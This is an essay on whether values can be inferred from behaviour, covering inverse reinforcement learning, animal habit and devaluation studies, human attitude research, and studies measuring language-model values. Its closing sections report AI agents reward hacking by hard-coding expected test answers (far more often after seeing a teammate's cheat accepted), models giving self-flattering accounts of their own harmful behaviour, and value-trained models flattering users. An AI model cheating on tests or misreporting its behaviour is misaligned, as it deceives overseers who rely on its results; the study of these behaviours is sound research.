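One might object that this kind of scepticism would also rule out learning from data in science. Infinitely many hypotheses fit any set of data, but scientists still learn about the world by preferring simple ones, so a learner with a strong preference for simplicity should be able to learn values too.

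This is a good reply when the learner has direct information about rewards. Suppose people score thousands of actions and a neural network learns to predict the scores. The scores rule out the simple hypothesis that every action scores zero, as well as the hypothesis that reverses all the scores. How well the network will judge unfamiliar actions then depends on which functions are simple for it, which is an empirical question. But Armstrong and Mindermann's learner observes only the agent's actions, and the simplest explanation of those actions might not include what the agent wants.

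Giving every reward function equal weight at the start doesn't avoid the problem either. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (2025) proves that such a prior can still favour some policies over others. For example, a walker can take a lane to an inn or a road that forks to a church and a castle. If an observer treats every ranking of the three places as equally likely, the walker's favourite has a two-in-three chance of being on the forking road, so the observer would expect him to take that road before seeing him choose.

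### Alice's call

Armstrong and Mindermann also describe how an agent could make the same choice in a poker hand with either of two opposite aims, without being irrational in either case. Alice is playing against Bob and has a hand that only one unlikely pair of cards could beat, but Bob has been betting as though he holds that pair. Alice can fold, or call and compare hands. If she wants money, she works out from the cards that she will probably win, and calls. If she wants to flatter Bob by letting him win, she judges from his confidence that he has the better hand, and also calls.

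More choices would soon distinguish the two Alices. If Alice knew Bob's cards, she would call with the better hand if she wanted money and with the worse hand if she wanted to please him. Most of the ambiguity in inverse reinforcement learning is of this kind.

A man who likes fair dealing would make the same choices as a man who wants nothing and follows a policy that prescribes those choices in every situation. Any evidence of the difference between them would have to come from something other than their choices. This case differs from a change of units because the second man does not have the first man's values in another form. He is more like the lookup-table robot at the till.

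*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) doubts that examining a system's internal states would settle such questions. It argues that neither behaviour nor internal states can provide an objective measure of whether a system pursues goals, because any measurement only shows how well some formal model fits the system. This is plausible when the competing models differ only in their units or in the placement of minus signs. It is less convincing in Alice's case, because whether her call depended on her cards or on Bob's manner is a fact about how she made the decision.

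Armstrong and Mindermann write a short program for each version of Alice. One calculates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above a half. The other estimates the chance from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is below a half. A reader who inferred from the code what each Alice wanted would be relying on the names of the variables, and would still have to check that the one called "chance of winning" stood for Alice's chance of winning.

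## Evidence from animals and people that one behaviour can have different causes

An experimenter who suspects that a behaviour has one of two causes can change something that only one of them depends on, and see whether the behaviour changes too. Experimenters can do this with a rat, even though nobody can read its program as one could read the code for the two Alices.

### Pressing a lever for food and pressing it from habit

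A hungry rat presses a lever and a food pellet drops into a tray. The rat may press because it wants the pellet and has learned that pressing produces one. Or the sight of the lever may trigger the movement, as when someone entering a dark room reaches for the switch even though they know the bulb has burned out. Psychologists call the first kind of pressing goal-directed and the second a habit, and the two look the same during training.

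In 1981 Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson found a way to tell them apart, now called outcome devaluation. Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson (2005) describe the experiment in *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain*. Hungry rats learned to press a lever for sucrose pellets. The experimenters then gave one group pellets followed by an injection of lithium chloride, which makes rats ill. A control group had the pellets and the illness at separate times. After several rounds, the first group ate fewer pellets. When both groups went back to the lever, which no longer produced anything, the first group pressed it less.

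The lack of food in the final test matters. If pressing had still produced pellets, the rats could have learned during the test that it now led to something nasty, which would have weakened even a habit. Without food, a rat could press less only by combining two things it had learned separately, that the lever produces pellets and that pellets are now bad.

Adams reported in 1982 that long training removed this effect. Rats that had earned 100 pellets pressed less after the devaluation, but rats that had earned 500 kept pressing. Manusky, Green and colleagues (2026), in *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice*, found the same pattern in 27 mice that worked for a flavoured drink. One group had two days on the final training schedule and the other had seven. Before each test, the mice drank their fill of either the flavour they had been earning or a different one. The two-day group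 pressed much less after drinking the flavour they had earned, but which flavour they drank made no difference to the seven-day group. In another test, the drink arrived every 20 seconds unless a mouse pressed the lever, which restarted the wait. The seven-day group pressed more than the two-day group, and so got less to drink.

Manusky and colleagues then used a drug to inhibit the dorsolateral striatum, a brain area that earlier work had linked to habits. With this area inhibited, heavily trained mice again pressed less for a drink after they had drunk their fill of it. So the two kinds of pressing seem to depend on partly different mechanisms.

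These results are evidence against equating what an animal wants with its recorded behaviour. They are consistent with the view that wants are dispositions, because the two groups of mice differ in what they would do when the drink loses its appeal. The results don't show that the heavily trained mice had stopped wanting the drink, only that their pressing was no longer good evidence of whether they wanted it.

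An experimenter can't infer a habit from the number of presses alone, either. Hu, Fujimaki and colleagues (2025, *Effect of the reinforcement rate on goal-directed and habitual choices*) trained rats for 15 sessions in which two levers alternated, each with its own reward. Rats that could earn a reward about every 90 seconds still pressed less for a devalued one, while rats that could earn one about every 15 seconds did not. When the experimenters reversed which group received more rewards in total, both groups pressed less for the devalued reward. Garr, Padovan-Hernandez and colleagues (2021, *Maintained goal-directed control with overtraining on ratio schedules*) rewarded rats according to how many times they pressed, and found that goal-directed control seemed to grow with training.

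Even one animal's actions towards one food can suggest different things about how much it values that food. Balleine and colleagues taught thirsty rats to perform two actions in order, such as pulling a chain and then pressing a lever, and rewarded the sequence with sugar solution in a single session. Eight rats had a lithium injection straight afterwards to make them ill. Another eight had it six hours later, too late to put them off the sugar. The next day, with no sugar available, the rats injected straight away performed the second action less than the others did, but performed the first action just as often. An observer who recorded only one of the actions would have concluded either that these rats wanted sugar as much as ever or that they had gone off it, depending on the action. In a further experiment, rats that had tasted the sugar again after the illness also cut down on the first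 action.

### The trouble with finding habits in people

In 2009 Elizabeth Tricomi and colleagues reported a human version of Adams's result. People pressed keys to earn two snacks and then ate one of the snacks until they were tired of it. Those with one day of practice then pressed less for that snack, but those with three days of practice did not.

Other laboratories have struggled to repeat this. *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (de Wit, Kindt and colleagues, 2018) reports five failed attempts to produce habits by extra practice. In one, 74 students pressed foot pedals to avoid shocks to their wrists, and the experimenters then disconnected the electrodes on one wrist. Students who had practised each response 33 times were no more likely to keep protecting that wrist than students who had practised it twice. Another attempt closely followed Tricomi's procedure, with 51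 people working for popcorn and M&Ms. The one-day group pressed about 2,100 times on average and the three-day group about 11,400 times, but the two groups were equally sensitive to devaluation.

Pool, Gera and colleagues (2022), in *Determining the effects of training duration on the behavioral expression*, ran the experiment in several laboratories and also found no effect of extra practice. But most participants in both groups hardly changed their pressing after eating until they were full. The researchers suggested that the task produced habits so easily that one day of practice was enough.

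Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, propose instead that many of these people still wanted the snack. They didn't have to eat it on the spot, so they might have been earning some for later. The researchers therefore used pictures of gold bars and diamonds that stood for money, and told 107 students after training that one of the two would now reduce their earnings. Of these students, 71 clearly changed their behaviour. The other 36 changed theirs less and also rated the devalued picture as less unpleasant. Apparent habits were rarer after long training (12 of 52 students) than after short training (24 of 55). In the data from the earlier snack studies, people whose liking for the snack had fallen least also tended to change their pressing least. Those correlations were only 0.20 and 0.28, so still wanting the snack may not explain why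 everyone who kept pressing did so, although a single rating of pleasantness is a crude measure.

Habits do appear in people when they have no time to think. *Interaction between habits as action sequences and goal-directed behavior under time pressure* describes an experiment by Hardwick and colleagues in which people learned to press a different key for each of four signals. One group practised for 4,000 trials and another for about 40. The experimenters then swapped the keys for two of the signals. When people had to respond very quickly, the first group pressed the old keys more often than the second. When they had more than 600 milliseconds, the groups did equally well. Deliberate control therefore seems able to mask a habit.

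However, different tests of habit do not always give the same result. In *Does time pressure reveal habits?*, Rafei, Suddell and colleagues (2026) gave two groups the same 1,440 training trials over six days, then tested each group differently under time pressure. One group had to switch to new responses for some of the signals. They often slipped back into the old response when they had less than half a second, and the rate of slips fell by 28 percentage points when they had more than a second. The other group had to stop responding for a devalued outcome. Their slips did not become less common with more time, and if anything became slightly more common. After correcting for people's general tendency not to respond when hurried, Rafei and colleagues found fewer slips with more time, but the drop was much smaller than in the switching test.

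If two tests of habit give different results after identical training, at least one of them may be measuring something else. This is a problem of construct validity, the degree to which a test measures what it is meant to measure. Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl set out the idea in 1955 for properties such as anxiety, which no single observation defines. They argued that researchers must say what the property should cause, what should cause it and how it relates to other properties, which is close to how Lewis defined a mental state by its role. Researchers must then check whether people's test scores fit. If the scores don't fit, either the test or the theory may be wrong.

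The dispute about snacks shows how hard it can be to identify the cause of a behaviour. The usual theory is that practice strengthens habits, so Vázquez-Millán and colleagues conclude that a test is not a valid test of habit if practice doesn't affect the results. Pool and colleagues kept the test and revised their expectations about how fast habits form. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues' conclusion is more convincing, because people were more likely to appear to act from habit when devaluation had failed to make them want the snack less.

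### Wanting food and liking it

Two rats can leave a sugar solution untouched for different reasons. One may have learned to associate the taste with illness, while the other may have lost nearly all of its dopamine, a chemical that brain cells use to signal to one another. Someone who measured only how much they drank would wrongly conclude that neither rat likes sugar.

In the 1980s most neuroscientists would have agreed, because they thought dopamine produced pleasure. The neuroscientist Kent Berridge recalls in *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* (2018) that he believed this too, and thought of wanting and liking as two aspects of the same thing, until his own experiments on rats changed his mind.

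The experiments used a measure called taste reactivity. *Lateral hypothalamus, nucleus accumbens, and ventral pallidum roles in eating and hunger* explains that the amount an animal eats doesn't reflect only its enjoyment, because the animal also has to approach the food and decide to eat it. So the experimenter puts a solution straight into the rat's mouth and films its face. Rats lick their lips at sweet tastes and gape at bitter ones.

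Rats with almost no dopamine still like sugar but do not want it. Berridge and Terry Robinson reported in 1998 on rats whose dopamine they had almost entirely destroyed with a toxin. The rats stopped eating and would have starved without tube feeding. But when sugar solution entered their mouths, they licked their lips as normal rats do. The lip-licking was not a fixed reflex to sweetness, because the rats learned to dislike the sugar and gaped at its taste after the experimenters paired it with illness.

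Wanting can also increase without liking. According to *Reconceptualizing anhedonia*, rats with raised dopamine run more eagerly towards sweet rewards, eat more and work harder for food, but changing dopamine doesn't reliably change their facial reactions. *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related* (2025) reports that in people, drugs that block dopamine lowered ratings of how much they wanted more food or drugs, but not of how much they liked them. Addiction may be an example outside the laboratory. According to *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On*, repeated drug use makes the dopamine system more sensitive. But addicts don't enjoy their drugs more and more or become content with smaller doses, though we would expect both if dopamine were pleasure.

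Theories of desire differ on what these rats want. On the action-based theory, the rat without dopamine doesn't desire sugar, because it is not disposed to get any, and the rat with extra dopamine desires it more than other rats do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes a pleasure-based theory, on which to desire something is to be disposed to feel pleasure when it seems to be so and displeasure when it seems not to be. On this theory, the rat without dopamine seems to still desire sugar, at least in part, and extra dopamine seems to leave the desire unchanged. The action-based theory fits ordinary speech better here, since it would be odd to say that an animal starving beside its food wants to eat. A defender of the pleasure-based theory could accept this oddity, as Strawson did about people too badly injured to be disposed to act.

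The evidence is a more serious problem for Carolyn Morillo's version of the theory. She identified pleasure with the release of dopamine, and identified desires with episodes of pleasure because those episodes also cause action. If rats can enjoy sugar with hardly any dopamine, pleasure can't be dopamine release. Timothy Schroeder regards pleasure as only one effect of the dopamine system, and holds that to desire something is to use representations of it to drive a kind of learning from reward. His theory allows for pleasure without dopamine, but it is harder to reconcile with the rats' learning to dislike sugar, unless that was a different kind of learning.

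Peter Carruthers argues in *Pleasure and Desire* (2025) that to desire something is to represent it as pleasant, and he distinguishes enjoying a thing now from looking forward to it. He could therefore say that the rat without dopamine enjoys sugar in its mouth but finds no pleasure in the prospect of it, and that an addict finds the prospect of a drug more pleasant than the drug. This reply is coherent, but lip-licking shows only the pleasure of tasting, so he would need another measure to show that the rat no longer finds the prospect pleasant.

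Wanting and liking, in this sense, are both different from valuing. An addict may want a drug intensely, no longer enjoy it, and value staying off it. *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning* treats cases where wanting and liking separate as departures from the norm that often involve artificial interference with dopamine, so what an ordinary rat eats is still fair evidence of what it likes.

### Whether brains compute values at all

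*Representations of Value in the Brain* (2015) explains that if brains choose the option with the highest value, as economic models suppose, then signals somewhere in the nervous system should represent the worth of different goods on one scale.

Camillo Padoa-Schioppa and John Assad found what looked like such signals in 2006. They offered monkeys different amounts of two juices and recorded from single neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex, an area just above the eyes. If a monkey choosing between one drop of grape juice and three drops of apple juice picks each about equally often, then a drop of grape is worth three drops of apple to that monkey, and the experimenters can express any offer in drops of apple. According to the summary in *Neural mechanisms of economic choices in mice*, the activity of some cells followed the value of one of the juices on offer. Other cells responded according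 to which juice the monkey chose, and a third group followed the value of whatever it chose. Later experiments found that electrically stimulating the area could bias or disrupt choices.

*Neuronal origins of reduced accuracy and biases in economic choices* describes these results as a long-sought validation of the construct of value. A matching signal in the brain adds evidence that choices alone could not provide, because choices show only that an animal behaves as if it compared values.

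Hayden and Niv (2021), in *The case against economic values in the orbitofrontal cortex*, doubt that the brain normally uses such a signal to choose. Cells whose activity rises with value may be responding to something else, such as attention, since a monkey probably pays more attention to a better offer. They also point out that people often choose by rules of thumb that don't require putting a value on anything. And an animal may learn directly what to do in each situation, without learning what the options are worth. A monkey that had learned to take one drop of grape juice unless there were more than three drops of apple juice would make the same choices as a monkey that calculated the value of each offer.

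The stimulation experiments partly answer this. They show that the area affects choice, but stimulating cells that store a rule could also change what a monkey does. Experiments that shut down or damage the area have given mixed results. *Medial orbitofrontal inactivation does not affect economic choice* reports no effect from shutting down one part of the area. *Orbitofrontal cortex control of striatum leads economic decision-making* (2023) calls the results conflicting and notes that researchers have found value signals in several other regions. Some neuroscientists think that the orbitofrontal cortex holds a map of the animal's current task, with value as one feature of the map.

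New combinations of familiar options are a better test. Suppose a monkey has chosen between grape and apple and between apple and water, but never between grape and water. If it values all three on one scale, its first choices between grape and water should be consistent with its earlier ones. If it has instead learned a separate rule for each pair, it has no rule for this one. Consistent choices would be evidence for a common scale but not proof, because a more general rule might also cover the new pair.

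The dispute is about "value" in the economist's sense, a number attached to an option at the moment of choice. Even if Hayden and Niv are right, a person can care about honesty all their life without their brain ever calculating such a number. But we may not be able to discover what they value by finding the neurons that score their options, because those neurons may not exist.

### Refusing by letter and accepting at the door

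Unlike rats, people can tell a researcher what they value, but what they say often doesn't match what they do. In the early 1930s the sociologist Richard LaPiere travelled around the United States with a young Chinese couple, at a time when prejudice against Chinese people was widespread. They visited 251 hotels, restaurants and similar places, and only one turned them away. About six months later LaPiere wrote to the same places to ask whether they would accept "members of the Chinese race" as guests. Of the 128 that replied, more than 90 per cent said no.

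The owners' stated attitudes may still have been related to their conduct. The person who answered the letter may not have been the one at the desk, and the letter did not describe a polite, well-dressed couple accompanied by a white professor. In 1963 the psychologist Donald Campbell also argued that it is harder to turn people away to their faces than to write "no" on a form, so a moderately prejudiced owner would accept Chinese guests in person and refuse them by letter, as most of these owners did. A truly inconsistent owner would promise by letter to accept Chinese guests and then refuse them at the door.

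In a 1969 review of later studies, Allan Wicker found that correlations between attitudes and behaviour were rarely above 0.30 and often close to zero. A correlation of 0.30 means that differences in attitude account for only 9 per cent of the variation in behaviour. Stephen Kraus combined 88 studies in 1995 and found a stronger link, with an average correlation of 0.38, or about 14 per cent of the variation.

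Attitudes correlate more strongly with behaviour when the question matches the behaviour. In the few studies Kraus found that varied this directly, the average correlation was 0.54 for questions that matched and 0.13 for questions that did not. In a 1979 study by Andrew Davidson and James Jaccard, women's general attitude to birth control had a correlation of only 0.08 with whether they used the pill over the next two years, while their attitude to using the pill during those two years had a correlation of 0.57.

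A broad value can be real and still predict any single act poorly, because each act has many other causes. In 1974 Martin Fishbein and Icek Ajzen found that attitudes to religion were only weakly related to most single religious acts, but strongly related to the total across 100 self-reported acts. *Predicting Behavior With Implicit Measures* suggests that correlations may also be low because a test measures how much someone likes a thing when the behaviour depends on how much they want it.

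We therefore can't tell from a low correlation whether people lack the attitudes they report, whether those attitudes are mixed, as Juliet's are, or whether other motives kept them from acting on those attitudes. The owners who served LaPiere's friends might have been unprejudiced, wanted the money, or feared a scene.

### When choosing and pricing disagree

Two measures of the same preference can conflict even when both concern the same simple options. In 1971 Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic published experiments with pairs of bets like these:

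- Bet P: a 35 in 36 chance of winning $4, otherwise lose $1.
- Bet $: an 11 in 36 chance of winning $16, otherwise lose $1.50.

On average they pay almost the same:

P: (35/36 × 4) − (1/36 × 1) ≈ $3.86

$: (11/36 × 16) − (25/36 × 1.50) ≈ $3.85

Lichtenstein and Slovic asked people which of two bets they would rather play and, separately, how much each bet was worth to them. Many people chose the safer bet but put a higher price on the riskier one. In the first experiment, 127 of 173 participants did this every time they chose the safer bet. Lichtenstein and Slovic later found the same reversals among gamblers playing for their own money in a Las Vegas casino. In 1979, the economists David Grether and Charles Plott tried to show that the effect was irrelevant to economics, for instance because people had too little at stake, but it persisted under their controls.

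No single ranking of the two bets fits both answers. According to a 1990 study by Amos Tversky, Slovic and Daniel Kahneman, the answers conflict mainly because people overprice the riskier bet. Being asked for an answer in dollars seems to make them give too much weight to the $16. If that is right, people's choices may be closer to what they want than their prices are, though the wording of a choice can bias it too.

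Reversals like these are hard to explain if the brain looks up a stored value for each option, because it should find the same value whichever question someone asks. They fit better with the view that people often work out a preference on the spot. That is plausible for two bets of almost equal worth that a person has never thought about before, but much less plausible for a mother's concern for her children, which she had before a researcher asked about it.

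### A devaluation test for shopkeepers

We can't tell from forty years of correct change whether a shopkeeper is acting from honesty or prudence, because both motives predict it. We need a test on which the two motives predict different behaviour.

The parcels for customers abroad are an outcome devaluation test, because those customers can't check the weight and so fair dealing no longer helps a man's reputation. Suppose we expect an honest man to send the full weight 95 per cent of the time and a prudent man 40 per cent. One full parcel then multiplies the odds that he is honest rather than prudent by 0.95/0.40, or about 2.4, while one short parcel divides them by 0.60/0.05, or 12.

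The experiments on habit show how this test could mislead us. A seller who keeps giving full weight when it does nothing for his reputation might be honest, or he might be acting out of habit. We could guard against this by giving him a task he has never done, such as describing the faults of second-hand goods in a letter. Hurrying him would not help, because people under time pressure tend to fall back on habits.

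We would also have to check that the devaluation had worked. Some of the people who kept pressing for a snack apparently did so because they still wanted it. Similarly, a shopkeeper may send full parcels to foreign customers because he suspects that one of them is a tester.

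## Measuring the values of language models by what they say and do

A language model is a neural network that engineers train to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection of human writing. Companies then train it further, often by rewarding the answers that human judges prefer, to produce assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. Researchers can ask a model the same question thousands of times with slight changes, which a person wouldn't tolerate. But it is hard to tell which of the model's outputs, if any, are evidence of values of its own, because the original collection contains people defending almost every value. A model can write fluently as a shopkeeper who cares about honesty or as one who is honest only because it is good for business.

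### Whether language agents have desires

In *AI Wellbeing*, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025) apply the main theories of desire to language agents, which are programs that use a language model to act and plan over time. Their main example is Smallville, a simulated town that other researchers built in 2023. Each resident starts with a written description of its job, relationships and goals. The program adds the resident's observations to a text file, uses the language model to pick out the important ones and draw conclusions from them, and has the model write a plan for the day. One resident's description included the goal of holding a Valentine's Day party. The resident invited everyone in town, asked what they would like to do there, and used their answers to plan the party.

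The action-based theory implies that this resident wanted the party, because it was disposed to do whatever would bring the party about if its beliefs were true. Interpretationists should agree, since the resident's many conversations make little sense without that goal. Representationalists look for an inner item that has a meaning and causes behaviour, and in Smallville they can find one written in English in a file. Lewis's kind of functionalism also implies that the resident has desires, because the designers gave the sentences in the file the roles that people ordinarily take beliefs and desires to have.

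Other theories are less favourable. Psychofunctionalists define mental states by their roles in a scientific theory of human psychology, and a language agent may be too unlike a human to have states with those roles. Liberal dispositionalists count feelings as part of a desire, so they would call the resident a borderline case at best unless it is conscious. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini prefer theories that leave feelings out. They argue that we could know visiting aliens had desires without knowing whether they were conscious. That seems right about aliens, but we might be confident about their desires partly because we assume they probably feel something.

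One objection is that a novelist can work out step by step what each of her characters would do, given what they believe and want. Her characters then seem to meet the same conditions as the residents of Smallville, but nobody thinks they really want anything. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini reply that a character is like a marionette, whose movements all depend on the puppeteer's thoughts about those movements. They suggest that nothing controlled in this way has desires of its own.

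This reply may exclude the residents too. The language model works out what someone with a given description would do, much as the novelist does, so if the model has thoughts, the resident looks like its puppet. The best answer is probably that the model is part of the agent. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini compare it to the agent's cerebral cortex, which controls a person's behaviour without making the person a puppet.

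Even if the resident wants the party, it may not value anything. Its goal lasts only until someone changes a sentence in a file, which a programmer could do in seconds. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini are more doubtful about a language model without such files, because its desires may not be stable enough for it to count as an agent. Experimenters can at least test whether its preferences are stable.

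### Choosing between outcomes

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked 23 models which of two outcomes they would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. The outcomes came from a list of 500, which included receiving a pet parrot and AIs gaining the legal right to own property. They asked each question with the outcomes in both orders, so that a habit of answering "A" would not look like a preference.

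They then gave each outcome an average utility μ and a variance σ², chosen to fit the answers as well as possible. The probability that the model picks x over y is

P(x ≻ y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y))).

The function Φ turns any number into a probability, with Φ(0) = 0.5 and Φ(1) ≈ 0.84. If x's average utility is 1 higher than y's, and both variances are 0.5, the model should pick x about 84 per cent of the time.

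A formula like this fits well only if the choices are fairly consistent, and it fitted the choices of larger models better than those of smaller ones. In the largest models, fewer than 1 per cent of the sampled triples formed a cycle, in which the model prefers x to y, y to z, and z to x. The researchers also asked open questions, such as which painting the model would save from a museum fire. The largest models named the option with the highest utility more than 60 per cent of the time.

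Mazeika and colleagues fitted the utility of N units of something as a ln N + b. Suppose a is 1 for both Japanese and American lives, but b is 2.3 higher for Japanese lives. Saving ten Americans then has the same utility as saving one Japanese person, because ln 10 ≈ 2.3. This is roughly the exchange rate they found for OpenAI's GPT-4o, although the model may deny favouring any nationality if asked directly.

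Mazeika and colleagues conclude that value systems have emerged in these models. Their results are good evidence that the models' answers form a consistent ranking. But such a ranking need not reflect what someone values, since a man who always chooses what will make him least happy has one too. The models' answers also had no effect on whether anyone was saved. In that respect, they are more like the letters in which hotel owners said they would refuse Chinese guests than like what the owners did when such guests arrived.

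The rankings also depend on the context in which the question is asked. Researchers who gave models questionnaires designed for people had already found that the results changed with the language of the prompt, the answer format and the order of the questions. Forced choices seemed more reliable, because Mazeika and colleagues got similar results when they translated the questions into seven languages or rephrased them. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) had five models make forced choices between outcomes, either in answer to a plain question or while working on a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script.

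The broad order hardly changed between tasks: the average rank correlation was 0.96, and saving a life, for example, stayed above receiving money. But on average 60.8 per cent of the 50 outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two tasks. That figure makes the instability look large because an outcome counts if it changed in any one of ten comparisons between tasks. Only 21.9 per cent of the individual comparisons showed a significant change. The exchange rates varied more. For the median pair of outcomes, the highest rate across the five tasks was 2.47 times the lowest. In a school essay, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing AI self-modification above preventing a death in six of seven world regions. In a video script it did so for two regions, and in the other three tasks for none.

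Trhlik and colleagues conclude that a measured preference belongs to a model in a particular context. However, their experiment can't separate a change in what the model prefers from a change in its guess about what the user wants to read. A pupil may defend a view in an essay that she doesn't hold. Sen's polite dinner guest takes a different apple when the bowl changes, although what the guest cares about stays the same. Asking the plain question doesn't solve this problem, because a model may also treat that question as a request for a certain kind of text. Trhlik and colleagues found that the model's reasoning in response to the plain question was formal and hedged, rather like a school essay.

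### Whether preferred outcomes motivate a model

Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether seven language models work harder for outcomes they prefer, as a hungry rat works harder for food it wants. They fitted utilities to each model's choices, and these correctly predicted an average of 94.4 per cent of held-out choices. They then asked the models to write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a competition. They told each model that a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if its entry won, using outcomes that the model had ranked either high or low.

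Other language models judged the entries without seeing what the sponsor had promised. Excluding ties, they preferred the entry written for the high-ranked outcome in 51.2 per cent of pairs, about what chance would produce. The models that wrote the entries could do better, as shown by the 76.8 per cent win rate of entries written after an appeal to try hard.

When the sponsor was going to fund something harmful, the models' entries won only 40.5 per cent of comparisons with entries written from prompts that mentioned no sponsor. This suggests that the models took the sponsor's promises seriously enough for them to affect the quality of the work, although words about harm may simply have triggered a reluctance acquired in training. One could also object that a conscientious translator does equally good work for every client. That is true of people who already do their best, but these models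 evidently had effort to spare.

The result is a problem for reading the rankings as desires on the action-based theory. If a model is no more disposed to work for its top-ranked outcome than for one near the bottom, then on that theory its answers are poor evidence of what it wants.

### Advice, action and the definition of a value

*Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (Rakshit, Zhang and Shen, 2026) compares the values a model endorses with the advice it gives. It uses 4,941 personal dilemmas and ten basic values from the work of the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, including security, achievement and benevolence. For each dilemma, the model marked every value as one to encourage, discourage or treat neutrally when advising the person. It also wrote advice twice, once directly and once after reasoning in four steps. Another model then marked which values the advice encouraged or discouraged.

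Rakshit and colleagues compared four models on 500 of the dilemmas, scoring how closely the two sets of marks matched, with 1 as a perfect match. The models scored between 0.44 and 0.48 when they wrote their advice without reasoning first, while random marks would have scored about 0.30. Reasoning first lowered the scores of three models, including GPT-4o (from 0.453 to 0.415), and raised that of Google's Gemini 3 Flash (from 0.477 to 0.498). GPT-4o often mentioned power, achievement and stimulation in its reasoning but left them out of its advice.

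These scores are low, given that the questions were about the same dilemmas the models then gave advice on. In research on people, matching the question to the behaviour like this produced much stronger correlations. Some of the gap probably comes from the scoring. Rakshit and colleagues counted advice as neutral on any value it didn't mention, so a model that endorsed six values but wrote about only the two most urgent would score lower. The models were also indicating which values to encourage in somebody else, and these may differ from the values they hold themselves. For example, an accountant who values honesty might still advise a frightened friend to keep quiet.

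In *Agent-ValueBench*, Dong, Feng and colleagues (2026) studied what models do when they have tools and a job to finish. They built 394 simulated environments and 4,335 tasks. Each task sets two values against each other without naming them. For example, an agent might have to choose between finishing on time and keeping a customer's records private. Psychologists checked each task and two sample solutions to it, one favouring each value. A language model scored what each agent did at every stage.

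The same model often ranked values differently in these tasks than in multiple-choice versions of the same items, but different models behaved much alike. All 14 put privacy among the bottom two values on a list about everyday life. On a scale taken from a personality inventory, 12 put conscientiousness in the top three and 13 put honesty and humility in the bottom two. This doesn't show that the models care little about honesty, because a different set of conflicts might have produced a different ranking. An agent with a job to finish will also look conscientious if it simply does the job.

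The results also changed with the harness, the software that connects a model to its tools. The scores fit two descriptions of the agent. If the agent is the model and the harness together, two harnesses make two agents, which may have different values. If the agent is the model alone, the harness is only part of its circumstances.

Dong and colleagues also offer a proof that an agent's values can differ from those of the language model inside it. They define a system's values, roughly, as the averages of everything one could measure in its output, so two systems have the same values exactly when they produce the same outputs with the same probabilities. The conclusion follows easily from this definition, but anyone who thinks the honest and prudent shopkeepers have different values will reject the definition.

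In *How Value Induction Reshapes LLM Behaviour*, Arora, Schluter and colleagues (2026) define the values of an AI system as behavioural traits that it can express in text. They don't think that such systems have agency or beliefs as people do, and they avoid questionnaires designed for people because using them assumes an agent with coherent preferences about the world. They picked 15 traits, including honesty, empathy and deception, and trained eight models to favour answers that expressed one of them. Training a model to express one trait also changed how often it expressed others. Training on any of the traits made the models' language more humanlike and the models more inclined to flatter and reassure the user.

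The definition suits a study of how text affects its readers, since flattery can mislead people whatever the motive behind it. But it also implies that a shopkeeper who praises honesty in public only out of prudence values honesty as much as an honest shopkeeper does. When human readers checked answers that a program had labelled as expressing a trait, they agreed with the label 99 per cent of the time for violence but only 38 per cent for empathy. Arora and colleagues suggest that people expect every chatbot to sound empathetic and notice empathy only when a chatbot shows more than usual. If so, the test has a construct validity problem, because the count depends partly on what readers are used to.

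### Asking a model how it would behave

Asking a model about itself would take much less work than building hundreds of environments. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) checked whether this works, using nine behavioural tests and 12 model entries from six companies. Some models were entered twice, once with step-by-step reasoning and once without. In one test, a user disputes an answer the model got right, and the researchers record how often the model gives in on each academic subject. They then asked the model to predict its own rates and measured how well the predictions correlated with the actual rates.

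The average correlation between the models' predictions about themselves and their actual behaviour was 0.04 when they saw only a description of the situation, and 0.24 when they saw the exact test questions. But the models did just as well, at 0.28, when Blandfort and Pawar asked them to predict the behaviour of "capable AI agents in general". The average of other models' predictions about themselves matched a model's behaviour even better, with a correlation of 0.35. The answers therefore contained some information about AI assistants, but hardly any about the particular model that gave them. The largest models were no better at describing themselves.

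A model can know something particular about itself only where it behaves differently from other models. Models find nearly the same academic subjects hard, but they differ in whether they break the rules they have been given as agents. Blandfort and Pawar estimate that up to 97 per cent of the measurable variation in this rule-breaking is specific to the model. The models predicted their own behaviour poorly there too, though those tests involve long interactions and the models saw only the start of each one.

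Asking models about themselves clearly made their answers more flattering. On tests where a high rate meant harmful behaviour, they predicted rates about 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general. Blandfort and Pawar also trained models on records of the models' own behaviour. This improved some predictions but also changed how the models behaved, so their predictions partly described their behaviour before the training.

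People are often wrong about themselves too. Someone can value honesty and badly underestimate how often he lies, so a model that predicts its own behaviour poorly may still have values. But we give weight to what people say about themselves partly because they have thoughts and memories that nobody else can inspect. Blandfort and Pawar found no sign of a similar advantage in language models. Given the same record of one model's past behaviour, a second model predicted the first model's behaviour better than the first model did.

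### What a low rate of cheating leaves open

Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave AI agents programming problems in which one of the tests was wrong, so correct code always failed it. The instructions forbade agents to write code that merely produced the test's expected answer, and told them to report any task they couldn't complete. When agents using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna worked alone, 7 per cent cheated.

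Other agents worked in teams and could read a record of their teammates' code. A program had labelled the code as accepted if it passed the tests. With the same model and the same rule, 4 per cent of the agents who saw only honest work in the record cheated, compared with 94 per cent of those who saw that a teammate's cheat had been accepted.

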